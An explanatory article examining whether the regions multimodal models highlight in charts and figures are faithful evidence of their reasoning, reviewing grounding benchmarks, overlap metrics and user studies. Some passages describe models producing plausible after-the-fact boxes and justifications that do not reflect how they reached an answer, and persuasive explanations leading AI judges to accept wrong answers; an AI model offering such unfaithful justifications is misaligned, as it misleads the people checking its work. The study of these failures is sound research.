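# Whether the regions a multimodal model highlights are faithful evidence of how it reads a figure

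## What is a highlighted region, and when is it faithful?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many such models can answer a question about a chart, diagram or photograph and also mark the part of the image that supposedly supports the answer. Here, "highlighted region" means any such mark, whether a box, an enlarged crop or a heat map. People tend to read the region as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Whether they are right depends on how the region was produced and what they mean by "explanation".

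The example throughout is a bar chart, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, that shows a company's sales in four years: 120 in 2021, 180 in 2022, 300 in 2023 and 240 in 2024. Each bar is 60 pixels wide, and one pixel of height stands for one unit of sales, so the 2023 bar measures 60 by 300 pixels. Its pixel coordinates, measured from the top left corner of the chart, run from 420 to 480 across and from 200 to 500 down. Each bar has its value printed above it and its year below. The chart also has a vertical axis on the left and a small legend in the top right corner. The question is "Which year had the highest sales?"

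The answer is 2023, and a model can reach it in at least two ways. It can compare the heights of the bars, or it can read the four printed numbers and ignore the bars. Most readers would accept a box around the tallest bar in either case.

### How an image enters the model

Most current multimodal models have a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes those lists together with the words of the question. According to Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen2.5-VL models (Qwen, 2025), the software resizes each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels and cuts the result into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. After encoding, it merges every block of four neighboring patches into one token, the unit the language model works on. If the software rounds to the nearest multiple, the bar chart becomes 812 by 588 pixels, which makes 2,436 patches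 and 609 tokens, 29 across and 21 down. The 2023 bar touches 33 of those tokens.

A token can hold information from outside its own small square, so marking those 33 tokens is not equivalent to marking the bar. Tokens exchange information through attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mix of what other tokens hold. In the Qwen2.5-VL encoder, 28 of the 32 layers limit this exchange to windows of 8 by 8 patches, and the other four connect every patch with every other. The language model then mixes the tokens further. A token at the position of the legend can therefore hold information about the bars.

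Research on vision encoders alone, mostly with photographs, shows that a token can lose much of the information about its own patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large encoders use some tokens to store information about the whole image instead. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* In the encoder DINOv2-G, a simple classifier could recover the position of an ordinary token 45.5% of the time, but that of an outlier token, one used for this storage, only 7.6% of the time. The outliers were better for classifying the whole image, with 68.3% accuracy against 50.0% for ordinary tokens. The effect varies by architecture. It is weak in the smaller DINOv2-S, and in PVT-b2, an encoder of a different design, the classifier recovered the position of the outliers every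 time.

Outlier tokens tend to sit on uniform background, which bar charts have plenty of. Their exact location seems to matter little. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows that editing a small set of neurons can move these tokens to arbitrary places. In the multimodal model LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, moving them out of the image left the average score over eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

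Position is still informative. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaVA 1.5 and LLaVA-Phi the information about an object sits largely in the object's own tokens. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) measured this in photographs in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token before the language model received them. InternVL3.5-8B then named the object in 33.2% of cases, down from 83.3%, while replacing a similar share of random tokens made almost no difference. Leakage of object information into other tokens is a more likely explanation for the remaining correct answers than guessing from context, because the team had selected photographs in which the models stopped naming the object once an editing tool had painted it out.

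Some visual information also moves from the image tokens into the text tokens. In experiments with corrupted images, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that text tokens that had absorbed visual information could be enough on their own for the model to recover the right answer. With an intact image, they were only a secondary source. A token's position is therefore only a reasonable first guess about where its information came from.

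### Five sources of a highlight

Five methods can draw the same rectangle around the 2023 bar, and each relates differently to the computation that produced the answer.

The most common highlighted region is a box whose coordinates the model writes as text after its answer. For the 2023 bar, Qwen2.5-VL would write 420, 200, 480, 500, in pixels. The later Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) scales both sides of the image to run from 0 to 1000, so it would write 525, 333, 600, 833. These models generate text one token at a time, and each token depends only on what came before it, so a box written after the answer cannot have influenced the answer. At best, the two draw on the same internal state. The model may instead have used its answer, "2023", to find the bar with that label.

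The photograph experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that naming an object and drawing a box around it are partly shared and partly separate processes. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and each task relied on a very small number of them. The heads that mattered most for naming were largely different from those that mattered most for boxing. Boxing still depended on the naming heads, which suggests that the model identifies the object first and then locates it.

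A model can also write the box during its reasoning, before it answers. The coordinates can then affect the answer, because they are in the text when the model answers. But the box adds only four numbers and no new pixels, and the model may give the same answer it would have given without them.

With a crop, the model requests a region, and the software cuts it out, enlarges it and returns it as new image tokens. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) write this process for an image I and a question Q as the sequence (T₀, V₀), (T₁, V₁), …, (Tₜ, Vₜ), A, where each T is a step of written reasoning, each V is the returned crop, and A is the answer. Because the model receives the crop as input, the crop can affect the answer more directly than a written box can. But the full image and the written reasoning also remain available throughout, so the model can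 base its answer on either of them instead.

Unlike written boxes, heat maps are computed from the model's own operation, using its attention, its gradients (how strongly a small change in each part of the image would change the output) or its response to altered images. This links them to the computation, but they reduce everything the model did with a patch to a single score, and someone has to choose the method. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) compared several methods in *VIGOR*, a benchmark of 1,000 photographs with masks for visual concepts, and chose attention because its maps agreed best with the annotated masks. That is a sensible way to find maps that look right, but it does not establish that attention tracks the computation better than the alternatives. In the same study, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B for better grounding (linking its output to places in the image) raised the agreement of its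 attention maps with the masks only from 27.5 to 27.7 on a 100-point scale, which indicates that heat maps and written boxes are not interchangeable.

Finally, a separate system may choose the region. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) takes a chart and a finished answer, separates the chart into labeled bars, lines or slices, and asks a multimodal model which labels support the answer. Finding a supporting region after the answer exists is called post-hoc attribution. The method works with any answering model, which the team counts as an advantage, but for the same reason the region carries no information about how that model reached its answer. ChartLens should select the 2023 bar whether the answering model compared heights, read numbers or guessed. The data pipeline of *Faithful-MR1* (2026) goes further by giving a separate model, Gemini-3-Flash, the question and the correct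 answer, and having it draw boxes around whatever is needed to verify that answer.

### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms come from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A highlighted region is plausible if a person would accept it as supporting the answer, and faithful if it reflects what the answer depended on.

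A highlight can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers "2023" by reading the four printed numbers, then draws a box around the tallest bar that leaves out the number above it. The box is plausible because that bar is the tallest, but it is not faithful because the model did not use the bar's height. If someone redrew the bar at half its height and left the printed 300 in place, the answer would stay the same. Suppose another model learned in training to name the second-to-last year on the axis, whatever the sales were. A highlight on the row of year labels would be faithful to that model, but few readers would find it plausible, because the labels do not show which bar is highest.

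Faithfulness and plausibility can also differ when the model's answer is wrong. If a model answers "2024" because it misread the 240 as 340, a box around that number may be entirely faithful, but an annotator who knows the correct answer would score it as a miss. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgments or human-provided correct labels to measure faithfulness, because both reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done and so measure plausibility. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Convincing but unfaithful explanations can do harm. In an example from their earlier paper, a judge who sees such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge who sees no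 explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they do not necessarily endorse. This assumption fails for the bar chart, because the 2023 bar matters only in comparison with the others, so no score for that bar alone can express its role. Partly because of such simplifications, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and they call for judging degrees of faithfulness, by task and by type of input, instead of giving a yes or no.

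For charts, it can also be unclear whether a highlight refers to tokens or pixels. A model's answer may depend on a token that sits over blank background but has absorbed information about all four bars. A heat map that marks this token describes the internal computation correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the blank pixels mattered, since painting over them would probably not change the answer.

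### Measuring overlap

Most published scores for highlighted regions compare the region with an evidence region, the part of the figure that annotators say is necessary to justify the correct answer. Write H for the highlighted area and E for the evidence region. Three measures are common:

- Precision is the area of H ∩ E divided by the area of H: the share of the highlight that is evidence.
- Recall is the area of H ∩ E divided by the area of E: the share of the evidence that the highlight covers.
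- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area of H ∩ E divided by the area of H ∪ E. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a box is exactly the right size, 60 by 300 pixels, but is shifted sideways by 30 pixels. The box and the bar each cover 18,000 pixels and share 9,000, so together they cover 27,000. The IoU is 9,000 / 27,000, or one third, and precision and recall are both one half. Most people would still say that the box marks the 2023 bar. Small shifts like this can lower IoU sharply for narrow shapes, which are common in charts.

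The choice of evidence region matters as much as the box. Suri and colleagues require a set of regions to be relevant, precise and complete. A set is complete if it covers all the visual evidence the answer needs. Justifying "highest" arguably requires all four bars, which together cover 50,400 pixels, and using them as the evidence region changes the scores.

| Highlight | Precision (2023 bar as evidence) | Recall (2023 bar as evidence) | IoU (2023 bar as evidence) | IoU (all four bars as evidence) |
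|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact box around the 2023 bar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Same box shifted by 30 pixels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The whole chart | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A perfect box around the winning bar scores 0.36 under the stricter annotation, about the same as a misplaced box under the looser one, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a highlight is incomplete or inaccurate. Studies also use different cut-offs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues average the success rates at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the misplaced box would fail all three. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) counts a box as being on the wrong object only when its IoU with the annotated box is below 0.1, so the misplaced box would pass.

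### Three claims to keep apart

When someone says that a model "grounds" its answer in a figure, they may be making any of three claims:

1. The region supports the answer.
2. The model can locate the evidence.
3. The model used that region to reach its answer.

The first claim is about the figure and the answer, and a person can check it without access to the model. A region drawn by a separate system can fully satisfy it. The second is about an ability, and overlap scores across many questions are reasonable evidence for it. The third is the claim of faithfulness, which no overlap score can settle, because a model that reads the printed numbers and a model that compares heights may draw the same box.

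Published work does not always distinguish these claims, and the word "faithful" does not reliably indicate which one a paper has tested. *HKVLM* (2026) separates the ability to propose regions that cover the true objects from what it calls referential faithfulness, the property that a region supports every category the system outputs. Referential faithfulness is close to the first claim. Liu and colleagues require that the written and visual steps have a causal effect on the answer, and that each contain enough information to derive the correct answer. The causal requirement belongs to the third claim. The information requirement concerns support, and a model could meet it with a crop that it then ignored.

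A correct answer does not show whether the third claim is true either. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that models can still answer standard benchmark questions correctly when the visual input is misleading.

Experiments can still address the third claim. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B synthetic strips of panels, each holding a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They found 16 attention heads that determine which panel matches the question. When they copied the output of those heads from a run on one image into a run on another, the model gave the letter in the panel that the copied output indicated in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. For that task, "the region the model used" refers to something specific inside the model that researchers can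 find and change. Charts are harder because the same fact often appears as a height, a printed number and a position on an axis. For charts, researchers usually alter the figure instead, hiding either the marked region or everything else, and check whether the answer changes.

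## What is the case for treating highlighted regions as explanations?

If a model answers "2023" and draws a box around the 2023 bar, a reader can confirm the answer without having to search the chart. The case for treating highlighted regions as explanations has three premises: a region lets a reader check an answer against the figure, a model that can point to the evidence has probably found it, and a wrong region is a sign of a wrong answer. If all three hold, a highlight provides most of what people want from an explanation, even when nobody knows how the model computed its answer.

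A reader can check an answer using a region from any source, but the other two premises are about the model. They hold only if the model's highlights and answers tend to be right or wrong together.

### Finding support after the answer

Suri and colleagues designed ChartLens to let users trace a model's response to particular chart elements, so they can notice when the model has made something up.

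ChartLens first divides the chart into elements. For a bar chart, it converts the image to black and white, traces the outlines and discards shapes that are too small or too irregular to be bars. For a pie chart, it finds the circle, unrolls it into a strip and looks for the edges between slices. These rules work poorly on noisy or low-contrast images and can pick up grid lines as data, so ChartLens samples points from each shape and passes them to the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation model, which returns a cleaner outline. For line charts, ChartLens uses a separate model, LineFormer, to find the lines, then cuts each one into equal horizontal intervals.

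The software then draws a label on every element and gives the labeled chart to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the question, the answer and a few worked examples in text. GPT-4o first checks whether the answer agrees with the chart, then names the labels that support it, so it never has to write coordinates. On the sales chart, the four bars might be numbered 1 to 4, and a reply of "3" would highlight the 2023 bar.

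Suri and colleagues' three criteria for a good highlight do not guarantee that it saves the reader work. For comparisons, a more complete highlight saves less searching. In a four-bar chart, highlighting bar 3 alone is relevant (it bears directly on the response) and precise (it leaves out irrelevant parts of the chart), but completeness arguably requires highlighting all four bars, which hardly helps the reader know where to look.

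The team tested ChartLens on its own benchmark, ChartVA-Eval, which has 1,244 questions about synthetic charts of airline filings, synthetic scientific charts from the PlotQA dataset and real charts from ChartQA. They compared it with GPT-4o, which wrote coordinates directly, and with Kosmos-2 and LISA, which mark the regions a text refers to. They scored bars and pie slices with F1, which combines precision and recall over whole elements, on a scale of 0 to 100.

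| Method | Bars, airline filings | Bars, PlotQA | Bars, ChartQA | Pie slices, ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartLens | 69.3 | 34.7 | 64.1 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o writing coordinates | 22.8 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Kosmos-2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| LISA | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

On line charts, ChartLens covered between 52% and 78% of the annotated points, with regions that took up 1% to 10% of the image.

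ChartLens's lead over GPT-4o's written boxes is large, but part of it probably reflects how precisely the regions are drawn. A region counts as a match only if its IoU with the annotated element is at least 0.9. On the sales chart, a box of exactly the right size would fail if it were four pixels too far to one side. ChartLens rarely makes such errors because it takes its outlines from segmentation, which follows the edges of the bars. The annotations may also favor the kinds of regions GPT-4o selects as support, since GPT-4o drafted them for PlotQA and ChartQA before people corrected them.

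For someone checking answers, precision and recall are more informative than the comparison. On real bar charts, ChartLens reached 74.5% precision and 56.3% recall, so it missed about 44% of the bars that annotators considered necessary. Missing bars matter most for counting questions, such as how many years had sales above 200. If the highlight covers only the 2023 bar, a reader who checks just that bar will find nothing wrong with the answer "one".

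### Where the answering model drops out

Suri and colleagues define attribution as a function

f : (c, v) ↦ A,

where c is the chart, v is the response and A is the set of supporting regions. The model that produced v does not appear in it, so a model that compares the heights of the bars and a model that reads the printed numbers get the same regions for "2023". In practice GPT-4o also receives the question, but that is the same for both models too.

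*ChartCitor* (Goswami, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that converts the chart into a table, finds the cells that support a given answer and maps them back to the image. The system accepts any answer, "AI-generated or otherwise".

ChartLens also chooses only among bars, lines and slices, and does not handle text such as labels and titles, so it cannot select the printed 300 above the 2023 bar. For the model that read the numbers, ChartLens could not return the region the answer depended on, even by coincidence.

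Defenders of post-hoc attribution can reply that many users need to check answers. An analyst who wants to know whether sales peaked in 2023 has no particular interest in how the model computed its answer. Similarly, a footnote in a history book shows that a source supports a claim, and few readers ask whether the historian first learned the fact there. Using a separate system for attribution can even help, because it may detect a conflict with the chart that the answering model missed. ChartLens has a validation step for this purpose, although the published benchmark evaluates only the marks and doesn't measure how often that step catches a wrong answer.

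This reply works for a single answer when the reader has the chart and can interpret it. It is much weaker for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a thousand charts that nobody will check. The model that always names the second-to-last year on the axis would get a good supporting region on the sales chart but fail on the next chart where sales peaked earlier, and predicting that failure requires information about the model.

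### How people respond to marks

*ChartCitor* includes the closest study of people checking chart answers. Five participants rated the marks for 250 question-answer pairs and judged 41% of ChartCitor's completely accurate, compared with 28% for GPT-4o prompted directly. One participant estimated that the marks could cut the time for ten documents from five hours to 20 minutes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the ratings concern the quality of the marks and the time saving is one person's impression. Goswami and colleagues do not report whether the marks helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

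The evidence on speed is firmer for text problems. In *HoT* (2025), language models highlighted the supporting facts in arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, and 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They took 47 seconds on average with highlights and 62 without. The paper connects its results to earlier findings that misleading citations lead users to trust wrong answers, so the students may have been faster partly because they checked less carefully.

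Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, asked people about the image points that a model writes while it reasons. Their model, ViGoRL, builds on Qwen2.5-VL and attaches a point to every reasoning step, which also improved its accuracy. The team took 80 samples from RoboSpatial, a benchmark of real scenes, and drew a blue circle about 100 pixels across at the point attached to a sentence of the model's reasoning. Twenty participants said whether the circle overlapped the thing the sentence described and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the circle helped them understand the reference.

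Participants judged 72.8% of the marks accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.8% to 78.7%. The average helpfulness rating was 3.81 for correct marks and 2.26 for wrong ones. Those averages come from a sample of only ten, and the interval for wrong marks runs from 1.57 to 2.94. The standard for accuracy was also lenient, because any overlap with the described region was enough.

The difference in helpfulness supports a modest version of the claim about checking. People can tell a good mark from a bad one when a sentence says what the mark should show, and they find the good one useful. But participants did not judge whether the model's final answers were right, and the study did not test whether the model had used the marked spots. Sarch and colleagues warn that users may over-trust a model whose reasoning looks plausible but is wrong.

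### Pointing and finding

A person who points to the tallest bar in a chart has usually seen that it is the tallest, so pointing is good evidence that they found it by comparing the bars. This evidence is weaker when the answer comes first, because someone told that the answer is 2023 can point to the right bar from its year label alone. A model can do the same if it marks a region after answering or after receiving the answer from elsewhere.

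In *RADAR*, Rani, Garimella and colleagues (2025) tried to make pointing more demanding by asking for evidence at each step of the reasoning. Their dataset has 500 line charts and 500 bar charts from ChartQA, with two questions per chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the reasoning from the chart, the question and the correct answer, and two annotators corrected it. The annotators then drew boxes for the answer as a whole and for each of the 3,599 reasoning steps. In a question about the average school attendance of Brazil and Yemen, for example, one step has a box for Brazil's 97.91% and another has a box for Yemen's 70.43%.

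Splitting the evidence by step seems to make the task clearer for people. The average IoU between annotators' boxes rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on line charts and from 0.58 to 0.65 on bar charts. Even at these levels of overlap, two careful people often draw noticeably different boxes for the same evidence.

RADAR's automatic method runs InternLM-XComposer2, an open multimodal model, twice. The model first receives the chart, question and answer and writes out reasoning steps. It then processes all of these together, and the software takes its internal representations from layer 16, where the chart is a grid of 35 by 35 patches. A window slides across the grid at sizes from 3 by 3 patches up to the whole chart. At each position, the software averages the patch representations inside the window and measures how similar the average is to the representation of the text. The most similar areas become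 the highlighted regions.

| Method | Answer, line charts | Answer, bar charts | Steps, line charts | Steps, bar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result among GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| RADAR, model-written steps | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| RADAR, human-corrected steps | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.136 | 0.197 |

The scores are average IoU. In the 2026 version of the paper, Rani and colleagues report an improvement over the baselines of up to 15 percentage points, but the absolute scores are still low. In the sales chart, a single box that sits half a bar's width off target has an IoU of 0.15 when the evidence is all four bars. The method's coarse grid probably contributes to the low scores. On an 800 by 600 chart, the smallest window covers about 69 by 51 pixels, which is wider than one of the bars and far larger than a point on a line.

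Better steps clearly help with bar charts, where human corrections more than doubled the overlap. This suggests that evidence is easier to locate when it is described well. It doesn't show that the model located the evidence in order to answer, because RADAR supplies the answer at the start. The internal representations also come from InternLM-XComposer2 as it processes a finished explanation, regardless of which model or person produced the answer.

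Rani and colleagues also tried reading answers from the chart with everything outside the region blacked out. The answers scored about 0.87 to 0.88 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are, but only about 0.51 on a second measure of similarity in meaning. Neither score measures how many answers were correct, and BERTScore can be high even when the two texts give different years.

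Their preliminary tests with existing models cast doubt on the inference in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 96% of 100 ChartQA questions correctly, yet its boxes on the RADAR data barely overlapped the evidence, even when it was given the answer. A model can evidently get information from a chart without being able to give accurate coordinates for it. The models tested date from 2024, and later ones may draw much better boxes.

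On the same 100 questions, annotators accepted Claude's reasoning in only 75% of cases, so at least 21 of its 96 right answers had faulty justifications. Rani and colleagues also report that supplying the correct answer cut reasoning failures from 51% to 25%. This suggests that models can often construct a valid justification once they know the answer, and the same may be true of a correct box. Pointing to a region is better evidence that the model found it when the pointing comes before the answer and without hints, as in ViGoRL, but even then the model may have based its answer on something else.

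### Wrong regions as warnings

Suppose a model wrongly answers "2024" to a question about a bar chart. If it then boxes the legend, the obvious mismatch gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer. If it boxes the 2024 bar, the box matches the answer, and the reader will notice the error only by comparing that bar with its neighbor. Boxes written after the answer may often be of this second, less helpful kind.

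The best evidence for the warning comes from document question answering. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a system that computes a heat map of the parts of a page relevant to the question and uses it to predict a box around the answer. It then crops the page to that box and reads the answer from the crop alone. When the system answered correctly, the box covered an average of 70% of the annotated answer area, compared with 13% when it answered incorrectly.

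Indrehus and colleagues also report a user study in which seventeen participants reliably distinguished right predictions from wrong ones and could recover correct answers from the explanations alone. Here the highlights helped people detect errors, which neither *ChartCitor* nor the ViGoRL study set out to show.

The design of the system explains much of this. If the crop misses the relevant text, the model has nothing to read the answer from, so bad regions lead to bad answers. When a model sees the whole figure and writes a box separately, its answer doesn't depend on the box in this way. Restricting the model to the crop probably also makes its answers less accurate. On PFL-DocVQA, a large set of document questions, CoExVQA scored 0.78 for how closely its answers matched the expected text, against 0.92 for Pix2Struct, a similar model that reads the full page. Pix2Struct also used eight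 times as many image patches, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap.

Document questions are an easy case for this approach, because the answer is often a name or number printed in one place. By contrast, a crop from a bar chart would have to include every bar or every printed value to show that 2023 had the highest sales.

To be a useful warning, a box that misses the evidence must also be fairly rare when the answer is right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and the box misses the evidence for 20 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, a reader who distrusts every answer with a bad box will distrust 35 answers, 20 of which are right.

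### When support makes checking worse

All of this assumes that a checker who sees supporting material stays as critical as before. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with AI models as the checkers. Developers increasingly use models in this role to train and evaluate other models. The results do not show how people would behave.

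The team kept the image, the question and a proposed answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Fourteen models served as judges, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL. Each judge saw the image but no reference answer, and rated the proposed answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and images that tend to make models invent details, with 96 wrong proposed answers and 84 right ones.

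The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, compared with 29.7% when they saw an ordinary written justification and 29.9% when they saw arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques. Generic text that offered no specific support did not make them more accepting, so the content of the explanation seems to matter. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On a separate set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

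The judges also rejected fewer of the right answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so overall accuracy dropped by less than two points. Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept answers, without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

When judges saw a plain explanation with a chart, they rejected 35.6% of wrong answers, down from 43.8%, and 13.0% of right answers, down from 25.0%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their accuracy would have risen slightly, from about 59% to 61%. But the explanations made them worse at catching wrong answers, which is what a reader checking for mistakes wants a highlight to help with.

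The test most similar to highlighting a region used photographs. For 120 questions, each paired with one right and one wrong answer, the team drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. The box marked that object accurately even when the answer was wrong. The rates below are averages over 12 judges.

| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
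|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Written explanation | 57.5% | 4.0% |
| Written explanation and red box | 50.3% | 3.6% |

Overall accuracy also fell here, from about 80% with no explanation to 77% with text and 73% with text and a box. With the box added, nine of the 12 judges rejected fewer wrong answers. The box always came with a written explanation, so the further drop of 7.2 points measures the effect of adding a box to text. A box alone might have a different effect.

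If a model wrongly answered "2024" and then looked up the 2024 bar, it would draw an accurate box around the wrong object. The experiment suggests that such a box can make the error harder to catch, at least for a model acting as judge. A person might do better than the model on a simple chart, where a glance at the neighboring bar is enough, but perhaps not on a crowded one.

On the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though explanations did sway Luna on the photographs. Across ten judges that saw persuasive explanations, telling them to be conservative raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect varied widely by model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered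 it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

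## When the answer is right, is the marked region right too?

Models now answer many questions about figures correctly, but the boxes they output often miss the evidence that annotators marked. Few studies report how many right answers come with a wrong box, though that share would be the most useful number for someone looking at an answer and its box. Most studies score only the boxes, and some give the model the correct answer before asking for a box.

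### Right answers with wrong accounts

For scientific figures, the closest available number comes from a check of models' written explanations. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,650 multiple-choice questions about multi-panel figures in *CrossPanel*, mostly from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. A typical question requires the model to find a sample in one panel and read its measurement in another. The models gave a brief explanation with each answer but drew no boxes. The team checked the explanations from 15 models on 251 of the questions.

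The check covered whether the model had picked the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, linked the panels correctly and read the value correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each explanation against the figure and a human-reviewed reference record. The share of right answers whose explanation contained an explicit factual error ranged from 8.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.6% for Molmo2-8B. Of the explanations for Gemini's 190 right answers, 16 contained such an error and another eight left part of the evidence unsupported.

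Guessing probably accounts for much of the high end of that range. Each question has four options, and Molmo2-8B answered only 45% correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, about four in ten of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. Lu and colleagues ran six models without the image, and they still answered 30% to 35% of the questions correctly. No region of the figure could be faithful evidence for those answers. Guessing explains much less of the error rate for a model that answers three out of four questions correctly.

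In one example, InternVL3.5-38B correctly named the molecular state a question asked about, but reported its population change as about −10 percentage points when the figure shows −6. A box in the right place would not have revealed that mistake. In another example, about cell shapes in humans and mice, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked the human group instead of the mouse group the question called for, but read the human plot correctly. Any annotator would have judged a box around the human data wrong, even though it would have marked what the model read.

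That model often seems to look in the wrong place. On 57 questions, the team gave it verified hints that named the right object and conditions but not the measurement. It then read the required value correctly in 42 cases, up from 29. Enlarged sections of the figure without the hints raised the number only to 30. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B did best with both hints and enlarged sections, which raised its correct readings from 25 to 36.

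### Boxes on diagrams

In *DRAGON*, Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) directly tested the boxes that models draw, using 2,445 questions about charts, maps, infographics, circuit diagrams and science diagrams. They gave each of eight models the figure, the question and the correct answer, and asked it to box everything a person would need to verify that answer, including labels, legends and axes.

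The team used two main overlap scores. One takes the best match between any of the model's boxes and any annotated box. The other merges all the model's boxes into one area and all the annotated boxes into another, then computes the IoU of the two areas. For each dataset, the table shows both scores for the model with the highest merged score. The scores range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over three ways of prompting.

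| Dataset | Figures | Model | Best single match | All boxes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Charts | Kimi K2.5 | 33.1 | 15.1 |
| Circuit-VQA | Circuit diagrams | Gemini 3 Pro | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| InfographicsVQA | Infographics | Gemini 3 Pro | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| MapIQ | Maps | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.7 | 28.4 |
| MapWise | Maps | Kimi K2.5 | 29.2 | 10.8 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 | 23.8 |

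These scores are low, though higher than those of the 2024 models in RADAR, whose boxes on ChartQA charts averaged an IoU below 0.04. One ChartQA question depends on two points for 1985, a favorable rating of 64 and an unfavorable one of 28. None of the eight models marked both accurately. They boxed titles, whole lines or parts of the axes.

The gap between the two columns indicates that models often find some of the evidence. When prompted to check and correct its first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 placed at least one box with an IoU above 0.3 on 96% of the MapIQ maps, but its merged boxes passed that threshold on only 44%.

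Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The annotators chose the smallest set of regions that would justify the answer, while two of the three prompts told the models to include more elements when in doubt. A model that followed those prompts would lose points for boxes the annotators had left out.

Iyengar and colleagues conclude that models often answer correctly without identifying the supporting regions. Their experiment cannot establish this, because it gave the models the answers instead of asking for them. It measures only how well a model can find evidence for a given answer.

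### Boxes across many charts

In *LongChart VQA*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated sets of related charts, with an average of 6.5 images per set, and questions that often require combining several of them. For 548 questions with clear visual evidence, they asked models to answer and box the key information in every relevant image, all in the same response.

They scored the boxes with a variant of IoU that subtracts a penalty for distance:

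mDIoU = IoU − ρ² / d²,

where ρ is the distance between the centers of the two boxes and d is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that contains both. Suppose the evidence in the sales chart is the 2023 bar. A box of the same size placed 100 pixels to the right has an IoU of zero and a penalty of 0.09, so it scores −0.09. A box around the whole chart scores about 0.03, because its center is fairly close to that of the bar.

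Every model that Xiao and colleagues tested had a negative average. Boxes that were merely too loose would rarely produce a negative average, so many of the boxes must have missed the evidence entirely or almost entirely. The team's examples include boxes drawn on irrelevant areas, slightly off target or around an entire plot.

Asking for boxes also lowered the best accuracy from 85.5% to 57.6%. The prompt required a list of boxes for every image, including an empty list for each irrelevant one, and then a second round of answers and boxes. This extra work may have disrupted the model's reasoning. If so, the boxes accompany a different, less successful attempt than the model would have made without them. The study reports accuracy and box quality separately, so readers can't tell how often a right answer came with a wrong box.

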